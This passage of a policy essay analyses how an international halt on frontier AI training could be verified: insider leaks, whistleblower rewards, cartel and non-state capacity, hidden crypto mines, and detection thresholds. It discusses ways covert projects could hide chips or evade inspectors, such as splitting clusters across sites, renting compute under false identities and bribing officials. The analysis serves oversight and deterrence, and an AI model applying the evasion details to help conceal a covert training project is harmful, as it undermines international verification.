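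AI models that can do AI research well could matter even more. MIRI guesses that if the top 500 human researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate. Inspectors could realistically keep track of 500 people, but not of every copy of a model. If a halt began after anyone could download a model capable of such research, every hidden cluster could run copies of it as researchers. This is one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

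### A supervised project to estimate the danger

The longer a halt lasted, the less sure governments would be of what a hidden project could do, because they would know roughly how many chips might be missing but not how much the methods for using them had improved. MIRI discusses a possible solution, a closely supervised "shadow" project run by the international authorities. It would use only as many chips as the authorities thought a covert project might have, and try to find out how far such a project could get.

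The results could help governments decide when to lower a computing limit or spend more on inspections. If the supervised team made little progress with 50,000 H100s over several years, 10,000 missing chips would look less alarming. If the team progressed quickly, governments would have some warning of what a secret project could do.

The supervised project might itself build what the halt was meant to prevent. MIRI's author says the proposal sometimes sounds like "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times like ordinary security testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. If international supervision could make such research safe, governments could allow supervised development and would have less need for a halt. The author takes no firm position and leaves the decision to negotiators.

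A more limited version would avoid part of the danger. The team could measure how little computation it needed to reproduce models from before the halt, and stop before making anything more capable. This would show how fast the required computation was falling, but not whether a hidden project could build more capable models. If the team's discoveries leaked, they would help a covert project. The team might also miss a method that the covert project had found, and governments would then underestimate the danger.

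## Insiders who help secret projects and insiders who expose them

A covert project needs people to design its models, obtain its chips and keep its machines running, and any of them could report it. Satellite images and power records can show that a building is in heavy use, but usually only someone who has worked inside can explain what it is for.

### How many people have the skills

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They add that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is commonly believed to be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher's figure of tens of thousands of capable people falls between the smallest and largest of these groups.

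A project that needs new methods may have to recruit from the few hundred leading researchers, but a team drawn from the tens of thousands of researchers in the wider field might be able to reproduce an existing model. Inspectors who watched only the most famous researchers would miss such a team.

The MIRI draft would let the authorities monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who have done restricted research. If forty well-known researchers left their jobs in the same year and stopped publishing, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. Governments could also give researchers incentives to stay out of secret projects. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work to reduce the risk that their skills would spread. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work at once, and paying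 them to do permitted research might cost less than monitoring them.

### What insiders can bring to a covert project

A researcher who leaves a frontier company for a covert project brings knowledge that nobody can confiscate. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. Someone who remembers which of fifty training methods worked at large scale can save the project from testing the other forty-nine. An employee with access to a model's weights can provide even more by copying a single file, and the project then needs no further contact with the employee that investigators could trace.

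Some insiders can help without knowing anything about AI. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors allege that a few employees of the server company diverted chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An official who hears about a planned inspection can warn the owners of the site. Scher therefore suggests that an international judge approve searches and that inspectors give very little notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded one.

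Recruiting insiders risks exposing the project. If only one researcher in five accepts an offer, a project that wants 50 researchers has to approach 250, and the 200 who decline will know that it exists. A private group has no good way around this problem, but a state can assign people who already do classified work, which means far fewer outsiders need to hear about the project.

### The chance that somebody talks

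People often say that big secrets always come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula in order to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years, and p is the chance that each person reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that all N people keep the secret for a year is (1 − p)^N, so φ is the chance that at least one of them reveals it. Grimes treats φ as a steady yearly rate of exposure. L is the chance that the secret has come out by the end of t years.

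Grimes estimated p from three scandals. The lowest value, 4.09 × 10^-6 (about four in a million), comes from PRISM, the US National Security Agency surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed. The highest, 2.45 × 10^-4 (about one in four thousand), comes from misleading forensic work at the FBI. For 1,000 people over five years, the lowest rate gives φ = 0.0041 and L = 1 − e^(−0.020), about 2%. The highest gives φ = 0.217 and L = 1 − e^(−1.09), about 66%. The table applies both rates to groups of other sizes.

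| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure in five years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |

For a project with 1,000 people, exposure could therefore range from very unlikely to probable. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) doesn't change these figures, because it concerns groups whose size varies over time. It replaces tφ with the sum of each year's φ, so the chance that a secret has come out can never fall, even if members die. People who leave a project still know about it, so if a project with 1,000 posts replaced 10% of its staff each year, about 1,500 people would know the secret after five years.

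Both rates depend heavily on how many people Grimes assumed knew the secret. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and spread that chance over everyone who might have known. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff. If only 1,000 of them knew about the program, the same calculation gives a leak rate 30 times higher. Grimes chose large head counts to make the estimates favorable to conspirators.

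The choice of scandals pushes the estimates the other way, because all three secrets came out and a secret that is still safe can't appear in anyone's sample. Grimes admits that this may bias the rates upward but expects the generous head counts to outweigh it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that the failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many secrets have survived. That seems right. The formula is useful for showing how the risk grows with the number of people and with time, but a government can't use it to judge whether a rival's project is likely to leak.

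Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough. Before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein and the agency employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had revealed parts of the surveillance, with little effect. Snowden had documents to prove the surveillance was happening. In the third scandal, the Tuskegee study, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Peter Buxtun, the official who finally exposed the study, had already tried several times, and another group had written to two national newspapers without result.

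A halt would make small leaks more useful, because an informant would only have to give inspectors enough detail to justify a visit, not persuade the public. Inspectors would also look for covert projects themselves, and Grimes's formula leaves out discovery by outsiders.

### Four cases

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years as a technician in an underground plant at Dimona that made parts for Israel's nuclear weapons. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), the Sunday Times article based on his account, explains that Israel had hidden the plant from satellites and inspectors beneath a little-used building. A special cooling system disguised how much power the reactor produced. Vanunu smuggled in a camera and took more than 60 photographs. Nuclear scientists who studied his evidence calculated that Israel had built 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the earlier estimate.

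One technician had corrected an error that had persisted through years of satellite surveillance, but by then the plant had been making warheads for about two decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004), Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the article appeared, and a closed court convicted him of treason. He spent more than 11 years in solitary confinement. When he left prison in 2004, he was still calling for Israel to let inspectors into Dimona.

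The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer parallel to a covert AI project, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how the Politburo set up an organization called Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. At its height it probably employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and the military's own facilities employed another 15,000. An anthrax outbreak near one of these military facilities in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists calls him the first defector from Biopreparat and reports that the program he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

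This case is a useful test of Grimes's formula because it wasn't one of the three scandals used to estimate the rates. For 65,000 people and the lowest rate, the formula gives an even chance of exposure within three years and a 97% chance within 15. Biopreparat went about 15 years without a defector. The mismatch would be smaller if most employees didn't know what their work was for. If only 5,000 knew, the 15-year chance falls to 26%. Either way, a state that controls its borders and punishes disloyalty can keep a very large program going for a long time.

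Pasechnik's evidence didn't end the program. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) uses Kremlin documents to trace what followed. The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990, and that August the Soviet foreign minister still had instructions to reply, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts made their first visit in January 1991, 15 months after the defection, and came away more suspicious. A second senior defector, Kanadjan Alibekov, followed in 1992. Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts still hadn't been able to visit some of the military sites. A halt with a working right of inspection might shorten such a delay, but a government breaking the halt would have strong reason to dispute access.

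The exposure of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is a less clear case, because insiders may not have revealed anything that spies had missed. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described the site at a press conference in Washington. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), this led to one of the most intensive inspections in the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

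Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) makes a good case against that conclusion. Reporting from December 2002 indicated that American analysts had suspected the site for about a year, based on satellite images and purchasing records. They had also given the IAEA its coordinates before the press conference. The exiles got an important detail wrong when they described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Someone may have leaked the information to them, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence did.

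An insider may still have helped at an earlier stage. The same Arms Control Wonk article cites a book's claim that the United States recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network that supplied nuclear technology to several countries. Covert AI projects might be vulnerable too, since a chip smuggler may be easier to recruit than a loyal government scientist. The timing at Natanz was also much better than at Dimona. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003), a pilot plant was nearly ready and the main plant was still under construction when the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003.

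The informant code-named "Curveball" shows how badly governments can go wrong by believing an insider. He was an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, found that he had invented his story and that he was the source of virtually all American intelligence on the laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Investigators later searched the country and found no such laboratories.

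There had been warnings about Curveball. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, describes how German intelligence refused to let the CIA see him or read the original transcripts of his interviews. The only American official who had met him had doubts. But the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that the Pentagon circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said, which must have made a single source look like a lot of evidence. The WMD Commission adds that analysts believed him partly because his story fit what they already thought. They had missed how advanced Iraq's nuclear program was before 1991 and didn't want to be fooled again, so they took evidence against hidden weapons as a sign of better concealment.

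Governments that feared superintelligence could make the same mistake and attack an innocent country. Vanunu was more credible than Curveball because he brought photographs and technical details that independent scientists could check. An informant on a covert AI project would ideally provide similar evidence, such as an address, a list of chips or a copy of the training code.

### Rewards, interviews and searches

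Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify restrictions on AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and whistleblower programs rank first among them. Scher expects whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the program that the US Securities and Exchange Commission runs under the Dodd-Frank Act. It pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. It also lets them stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation. Rewards under a halt would need another source of money, because a government running a covert project wouldn't pay a fine. Other governments could base the reward on the value of the hidden chips. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so a 10% reward would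 be about $300 million. Governments should pay only after inspectors have confirmed the report, because the money would also attract false reports.

Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum seems at least as important as money when the project belongs to a repressive state, since many people who would risk their own safety wouldn't leave their children behind to be punished.

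Inspectors could also question researchers directly, as they can question staff at a facility under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft gives this job to American and Chinese interviewers and allows the researcher's own government to supervise, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. But a researcher is unlikely to admit to a covert project in front of an official from the government that runs it. Private interviews would be more informative, if states agreed to them.

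Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. When an offense is rare, even a fairly good test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 researchers, 20 of whom work on a covert project, and the test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 guilty people and 998 innocent ones. A failed test might justify another look at someone's travel or finances, but not an accusation.

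In a sting operation, agents pretend to recruit for a covert project or offer to buy chips for one. Scher suggests using stings to catch willing researchers and chip owners. More broadly, stings would make genuine offers look suspicious, so private groups would find it harder to recruit. They would have little effect on a state that assigns its own trusted employees to the project.

Political leaders could also state clearly that working on a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. Scher gives the precedent of a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who is secretly sponsoring the project may make such a statement insincerely, but subordinates can still cite it as official when they object.

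### Auditors inside known organizations

Restrictions on research depend on human witnesses even more than limits on large training runs do, because a useful experiment may need only eight chips. The MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape inspection, and more efficient AI chips. It divides this research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and banned work. An international body would decide where the boundaries lie. Employees will find it harder to know whether they have anything to report if those boundaries are hard to understand.

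Companies that used to develop frontier AI would still have skilled staff and a lawful business running existing models. The draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside selected companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Auditors at an AI company could attend meetings, examine research plans before work begins and ask why a team's project had changed. Scher also proposes using AI to screen the company's code, so that human inspectors see only the suspicious parts.

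Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Scher expects this inexpensive measure to fail against a highly competent violator, but it would force a cheating company either to mislead several of its own employees or to involve them in a lie. Each of them could later become a witness.

An auditor can't enter a laboratory that nobody has declared, but might notice when a known company's researchers, chips or unpublished results start disappearing. Such close monitoring could also do harm, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programs carry less of this risk because they don't require constant surveillance of everyone.

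### Why witnesses might stay silent

A potential witness has reason to fear a punishment like Vanunu's, and other governments could do worse. Rewards don't help someone who can't contact inspectors safely or leave the country. A state could also keep its most important researchers and their families in closed towns, although their disappearance might attract attention.

Some people would stay silent because they believed in the project. According to Davis, the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty without believing that the United States would give up such weapons. A researcher who thinks the other side is cheating may see secret work as self-defense. Convincing evidence that the other side has stopped could therefore reassure governments and also make insiders more willing to talk.

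Other insiders would not know enough to report the project's purpose. The WMD Commission notes that few people, even at high levels of the Iraqi government, had access to much of what American intelligence wanted to learn. A technician at a hidden data center might replace failed parts for years without learning what the machines were training. A chip registry would make this technician a useful witness, because an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was doing. The technician would need to report only its location and approximate number of chips.

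AI systems that can do research could let a secret project operate with fewer people who know about it. If they cut the number who know its purpose from 1,000 to 50, the five-year chance of exposure at Grimes's highest rate would fall from 66% to 6%. The project would still need builders, suppliers and technicians, but they would probably know less. Inspectors would then have to rely more on finding the chips.

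## Whether criminal and other non-state groups could train frontier AI

When MIRI defended its draft agreement online, a reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The reader argued that cartels are rich, hard to defeat and interested in unusual weapons, and that a halt would leave plenty of idle chips for them to buy. The reader also argued that a surprising number of researchers might defect to them, and that a secret lead would be very tempting once everyone else had stopped.

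A MIRI researcher agreed that the problem was non-trivial but didn't expect many idle chips. The draft lets companies keep running existing models on monitored chips, so legal demand for the chips would stay strong. The researcher added that few people know how to build frontier AI and most of them would face social pressure not to help a cartel. Governments would also crack down on smuggling and recruitment, as they do to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

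The point about idle chips holds only if inference stays legal. If governments closed data centers until better verification equipment was ready, owners would have millions of chips earning nothing, and some might be tempted to sell a few. But inspectors would have counted the chips, and an owner would find it hard to explain why 10,000 were missing. The rest of the reply depends on how many of a project's requirements a rich criminal group could buy.

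### The price of a cluster

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), was $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At $38 billion per gigawatt and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s would cost about $490 million, including the building and equipment.

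The table adds two years of electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Epoch AI uses for American sites. It also assumes a staff of 100 paid $1 million a year each, since the project would have to pay people enough to risk prison.

| Cost over two years | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, building and equipment | $490 million | $4.9 billion |
| Electricity | $22 million | $220 million |
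| Staff | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $710 million | about $5.3 billion |

These are legal prices, and smuggled chips would cost more. A site in Atlanta that xAI uses, which is about the smaller size, holds around 11,500 H100-equivalents and cost an estimated $660 million, according to data published by Globaia. That estimate seems to come from Epoch AI's own cost model, so it illustrates the cost but doesn't independently confirm it.

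Some criminal organizations earn this kind of money. A United Nations estimate reported in Vallarta Daily's *Mexico’s drug cartels generate over $12 billion annually* puts the income of all Mexican drug groups at $12.1 billion a year. Paying for the larger cluster would take 44% of that, and the money is split among rival groups that are often at war with each other. For a single organization, the best clue is a court judgment reported in HSToday's *Sinaloa Cartel Co-Founder Ismael “El Mayo” Zambada Garcia Sentenced to Life*, which ordered Zambada to forfeit $15 billion after a career of nearly four decades. That averages about $400 million a year, though a forfeiture order doesn't mean the money still exists. A large cartel could therefore probably afford the smaller cluster if its leaders wanted it badly enough, but the larger one looks too expensive.

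Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment, are much poorer. Together they took about $820 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Police action had split the business among many small groups, and the median payment was about $60,000. A gang would need nearly 12,000 payments of that size to fund the smaller cluster.

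North Korea's hackers have made far more money. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that they stole an estimated $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 59% of the total stolen worldwide. About $1.5 billion came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit, enough to pay for two of the smaller clusters. But these hackers work for a government, so their income is weak evidence of what private criminals could afford.

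For a criminal group, moving the money would be easy compared with the other steps in training a frontier model. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

### Chips, experts and a safe site

A cartel would be better at smuggling chips than most private groups. The Jalisco cartel, for example, controls important Mexican ports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mexico's Drug War*. But a cartel would still need sellers. One Chinese black-market seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and at that size 10,000 chips would take about 40 orders. After a halt, any of those sellers might be a police agent or report the deal for a reward, so getting a few hundred chips still seems more realistic.

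Criminal and other non-state groups sometimes manage difficult engineering. *Designing Danger*, a set of case studies from START, an American terrorism research center, covers submarines built by the Colombian rebel group FARC and tunnels dug by Hamas. The most relevant case is an encrypted radio network that the Mexican cartel Los Zetas built between 2006 and 2011. *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson 2016) describes how the network grew to stretch from Texas to Guatemala and lasted six years despite opposition from the government and rival cartels. Vice's *Los Zetas Drug Cartel Have Their Own Radio Network* reports that the equipment was available on the open market and that the cartel got its engineers by kidnapping them.

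Kidnapping would probably work less well for AI research. A captor can easily check whether a radio tower works, but if a training run fails, the captor can't easily tell whether the researcher made an honest mistake, deliberately chose a bad method, or was attempting something nobody could have done. The disappearance of several well-known AI researchers during a halt would also start the search the cartel wanted to avoid.

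A project needs less expertise when published instructions cover more of the work. Cartels are good at spreading a known method. Brookings' *The spiking threat* describes how Mexican groups set up methamphetamine laboratories across Europe and in Africa and taught local partners their process. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who studied terrorist weapons programs, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe, but that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

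Training a modest model from published code is now fairly close to following instructions, but training a frontier model still requires expertise, and only a few hundred people do it well. Most of them could earn a great deal legally before a halt and would have other options after one.

The site would also have to stay safe for months or years. The radio network lasted because Los Zetas operated so freely in their areas and could lose one mast without losing the rest. A cluster puts half a billion dollars of equipment in one building. Even cartel leaders, who can move, get caught. In February 2026, Mexican authorities killed the Jalisco cartel's leader, El Mencho, with help from American intelligence. A foreign government that feared superintelligence would presumably search much harder for a cartel's data center than anyone searched for radio masts.

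AI companies are therefore the private organizations best placed to break a halt, because they would already have the chips, experts and buildings. However, inspectors would know where to find these companies.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test so far of what a rich private group can do with a difficult weapon. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts its assets at $1 billion, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should bring about the apocalypse.

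The police left the cult Aum Shinrikyo free to work for years. Families complained from 1989 that it was kidnapping and beating people. In 1993, members sprayed what they hoped was anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and neighbors complained about the stench. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the police took samples but didn't have them tested until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway two years later. When a strange smell spread from another Aum compound in July 1994, members turned the police away at the entrance, and the police didn't pursue the matter.

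Even so, the biological program failed completely. Aum brewed an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that it thought contained botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even a member who slipped into a tank of it. Aum's anthrax was a vaccine strain, and its homemade sprayer spouted liquid instead of producing a mist. The program's head had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and would have failed at several later steps even if it had.

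Aum was more successful with the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill seven people in Matsumoto in 1994 and twelve in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The subway attack injured another 5,500. According to the Senate staff, the cult meant to kill tens of thousands and might have done so with a better batch of sarin and a better way of spreading it.

Even the little police attention Aum received set back its weapons work considerably. After officers arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, though the police didn't know what the facilities were for. In 1994 it apparently destroyed its only tested sarin truck out of a similar fear, which may be why the subway attackers used plastic bags. A group with a large computing cluster would find it much harder to dismantle and rebuild everything each time it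 feared a raid.

Aum's failures also had causes that another group might avoid. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for the failure of its nuclear and chemical engineering. The cult looked into earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept. A cartel run for profit, for example, would presumably be more disciplined. AI developers also get quicker feedback than Aum did, since they can measure every few hours whether a model is improving.

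But other non-state groups would probably have the same trouble with recruitment as Aum. It attracted many young scientists and engineers, but failed to hire the Russian chemical weapons specialists it wanted and had little success with biologists. After the subway attack, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). No such attack on the scale they feared has followed. Few groups have tried, so this is weak evidence about what a determined group could do, but it suggests that non-state groups seldom have both the money and the right experts.

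### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Criminals already run large amounts of hidden computing. Bitcoin miners earn coins by using machines to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and electricity is their main running cost, so some steal it. Malaysia's national utility found 13,827 premises stealing electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). A deputy minister more recently put the loss at 700 million ringgit a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

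At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the stolen electricity averaged about 220 megawatts, enough to run more than 100,000 H100s. But each site was small, and the average theft was worth about $80,000, enough to power around 70 H100s for a year.

The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how the authorities find the mines. They use drones to look for unexpected heat, and police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents report strange bird noises, which turn out to be recordings that the miners play to cover the sound of their machines. Miners use heat shields and security cameras, and move between empty shops and abandoned houses to avoid being caught. The deputy minister in charge of the crackdown sees this movement as a sign of organized crime.

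Officials logged about 3,000 cases in roughly the first nine months of 2025. They detected many mines, but thousands had still been able to start. Nobody knows how many went unnoticed, or how long the average mine ran before someone found it.

A hidden AI cluster would have one advantage over these miners. It wouldn't need to steal electricity, which makes up only 3 or 4% of the costs in the table above, so it could pay its bills and avoid the unexplained power losses that lead the utility to many mines. In other respects, mining is much easier to hide. Each mining machine works alone, so a raid on one site doesn't affect the others, and the owner can buy replacements legally. Bitcoin machines are also useless for training AI. A project with 10,000 H100s would need about 140 sites of the average Malaysian size, and would lose some of its computing power because distributed training is less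 efficient. A raid on any site would cost the project about $2 million in chips that it might never replace, and would alert inspectors to look for the rest.

The Malaysian mines are therefore good evidence that a criminal group could hide 70 chips for a while, but much weaker evidence that it could keep 10,000 chips working together.

### Cheaper ways to get a dangerous model

Few criminals need to train a frontier model. Someone who wants help with fraud or hacking can download a model's weights and change its behavior with some further training. The most further training that the MIRI draft allows, 10^23 FLOP, costs about $190,000 on rented H100s running at 40% of rated speed. That estimate assumes a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that as the price in actual rental deals in mid-October 2026, when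 the median advertised price was $3.53. Most of the useful changes need far less training.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry more about this sort of misuse than about a criminal superintelligence project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A halt would not remove that danger, but it would stop developers from releasing stronger models.

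A group could also steal a model that its developer had kept private. The Record reports that the average price criminals pay for access to a hacked company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. That price reflects a glut of poorly protected victims, so it is weak evidence about AI developers, which have much more reason to guard their weights. Still, North Korea's thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges show that skilled hackers can get past the security of companies with billions of dollars to protect. A group that stole a finished model would not need the experts who built it, though it would still need a modest number of chips to run it.

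A group that rented computers under a false name wouldn't need to buy or house chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would cost about $1.9 million at October's price, and 10^26 FLOP about $190 million. A shell company could pay either bill. But the rented chips would be declared ones, so the group would have to deceive both the data center's owner and the inspectors about who was paying and what the chips were doing. Today this may be fairly easy for small jobs, because large training runs are legal and providers have less reason to check for them. Under a halt with working checks on declared chips, a false identity wouldn't be enough to hide a long run on thousands of them.

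### If training becomes cheaper

The case against a cartel project rests partly on cost, which algorithmic progress lowers. The table shows the price of renting enough H100 time to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, if rental prices stay the same.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | $190 million | $5.3 million | $150,000 |
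| Threefold | $190 million | $21 million | $2.3 million |
| A tenth of the sixfold pace | $190 million | $130 million | $93 million |

At the sixfold rate, a successful ransomware gang could pay for such a run within two years, and the few hundred chips a private group might hide would be enough for it. If a halt slowed research to a tenth of that pace, the same model would still be a major expense for a cartel after four years. Private groups therefore have more to gain than states do from methods that leak or that researchers keep publishing, because a state could afford to train the model without them.

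A downloaded AI system that could do research might supply the expertise that cheaper training doesn't. Recruitment trouble like Aum's would then matter much less to a cartel. The MIRI researcher's reply relied heavily on the shortage of skilled people, so it would need to rely on the control of chips instead.

### When a government protects the group

A government could provide most of what criminals lack. It could give them a guarded building and a power supply, lend them engineers, and tell the local police to stay away. But it would then be hosting a covert project on its own territory, and other countries could inspect, sanction or threaten it as they would any state that broke the halt. If a gang worked without state support, they would have no government to act against.

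Corrupt officials can provide some of this protection without a decision by the national government. Aum is thought to have spent as much as $12 million on payments to well-placed Russians, and the chairman of Russia's National Security Council was its senior partner at a university it ran in Moscow. It got offices and other property that way, and it also bought a military helicopter in Russia, but it didn't get the weapons engineers. Bribes might hide a warehouse with a few hundred chips from a local inspector, but hiding a site that drew 13 megawatts for two years would involve many more officials, any of whom could sell the secret.

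A government that wants to stop a cartel but can't control its territory would probably want foreign help to find the cartel's data center. Mexico, for example, accepted American help against the leader of the Jalisco cartel. A government that knows about a project, denies it, and hopes to share in the results would be harder to deal with. Inspectors might never prove that it had given the orders, so a halt would work better if each country were responsible for any large cluster on its soil, whoever owned it.

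## How much detection is enough to deter cheating

A halt can survive some cheating, but it fails if a covert project builds something dangerous before other governments can stop it, or if states come to expect that cheats will get away with it. Inspectors therefore need to find dangerous projects early enough for governments to act, and often enough that most potential violators never start one, but they don't need to find every hidden chip. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warnings that are early and reliable. They count a warning as early if it comes before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage.

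A simple formula gives an idea of how likely detection has to be. Suppose a state would gain G if its covert project succeeded and lose C if others detected it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below G / (G + C). A 20% chance is enough to deter the state if the loss would be four times the gain, but the chance has to reach 90% if the gain would be nine times the loss.

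A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would put G very high and might accept almost any risk, while one that expected to lose control of it would see no gain in succeeding. Inspectors can't set either value. Deterrence also depends on how likely a state's leaders think discovery is, which may differ from the real chance.

### Timely detection

The stated objective of the IAEA's standard agreement for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Inspectors call detection timely if it comes before a state could turn the diverted material into a weapon. A significant quantity is roughly what one bomb requires, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

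The IAEA's 2022 glossary estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to make bomb components from different materials. It would take seven to ten days with plutonium metal, one to three months with plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use these times to decide how often to check each material.

Inspectors can't always check a plant every ten days. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA explained that a full inventory of a plant processing plutonium could take longer than seven to ten days and required the plant to stop work, so an inventory every ten days would have meant no production. The agency settled for a goal of two to three weeks for the most dangerous materials, and relied on partial inventories, cameras and seals between full ones.

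For AI, the nearest equivalent is the time a covert project needs to finish a dangerous training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months, and 10,000 would need more than three years. These deadlines are much less certain than the nuclear ones, which are based on the roughly known amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount.

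Suppose a covert project faces a steady 40% chance of discovery each year. Its chance of still being secret is 60% after one year, 36% after two, and about 22% after three. A project that needed three years would therefore probably fail. One that needed only four months would have an 84% chance of finishing undiscovered, unless its larger size made it easier to find. Inspectors might also catch it earlier, while it was still collecting chips or preparing its site.

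Governments also need time to respond. If they took six months to confirm a discovery and agree on what to do, they would be too late to stop a three-year project discovered in its last six months. The chance of failing to stop the project would rise from 22% to 28%.

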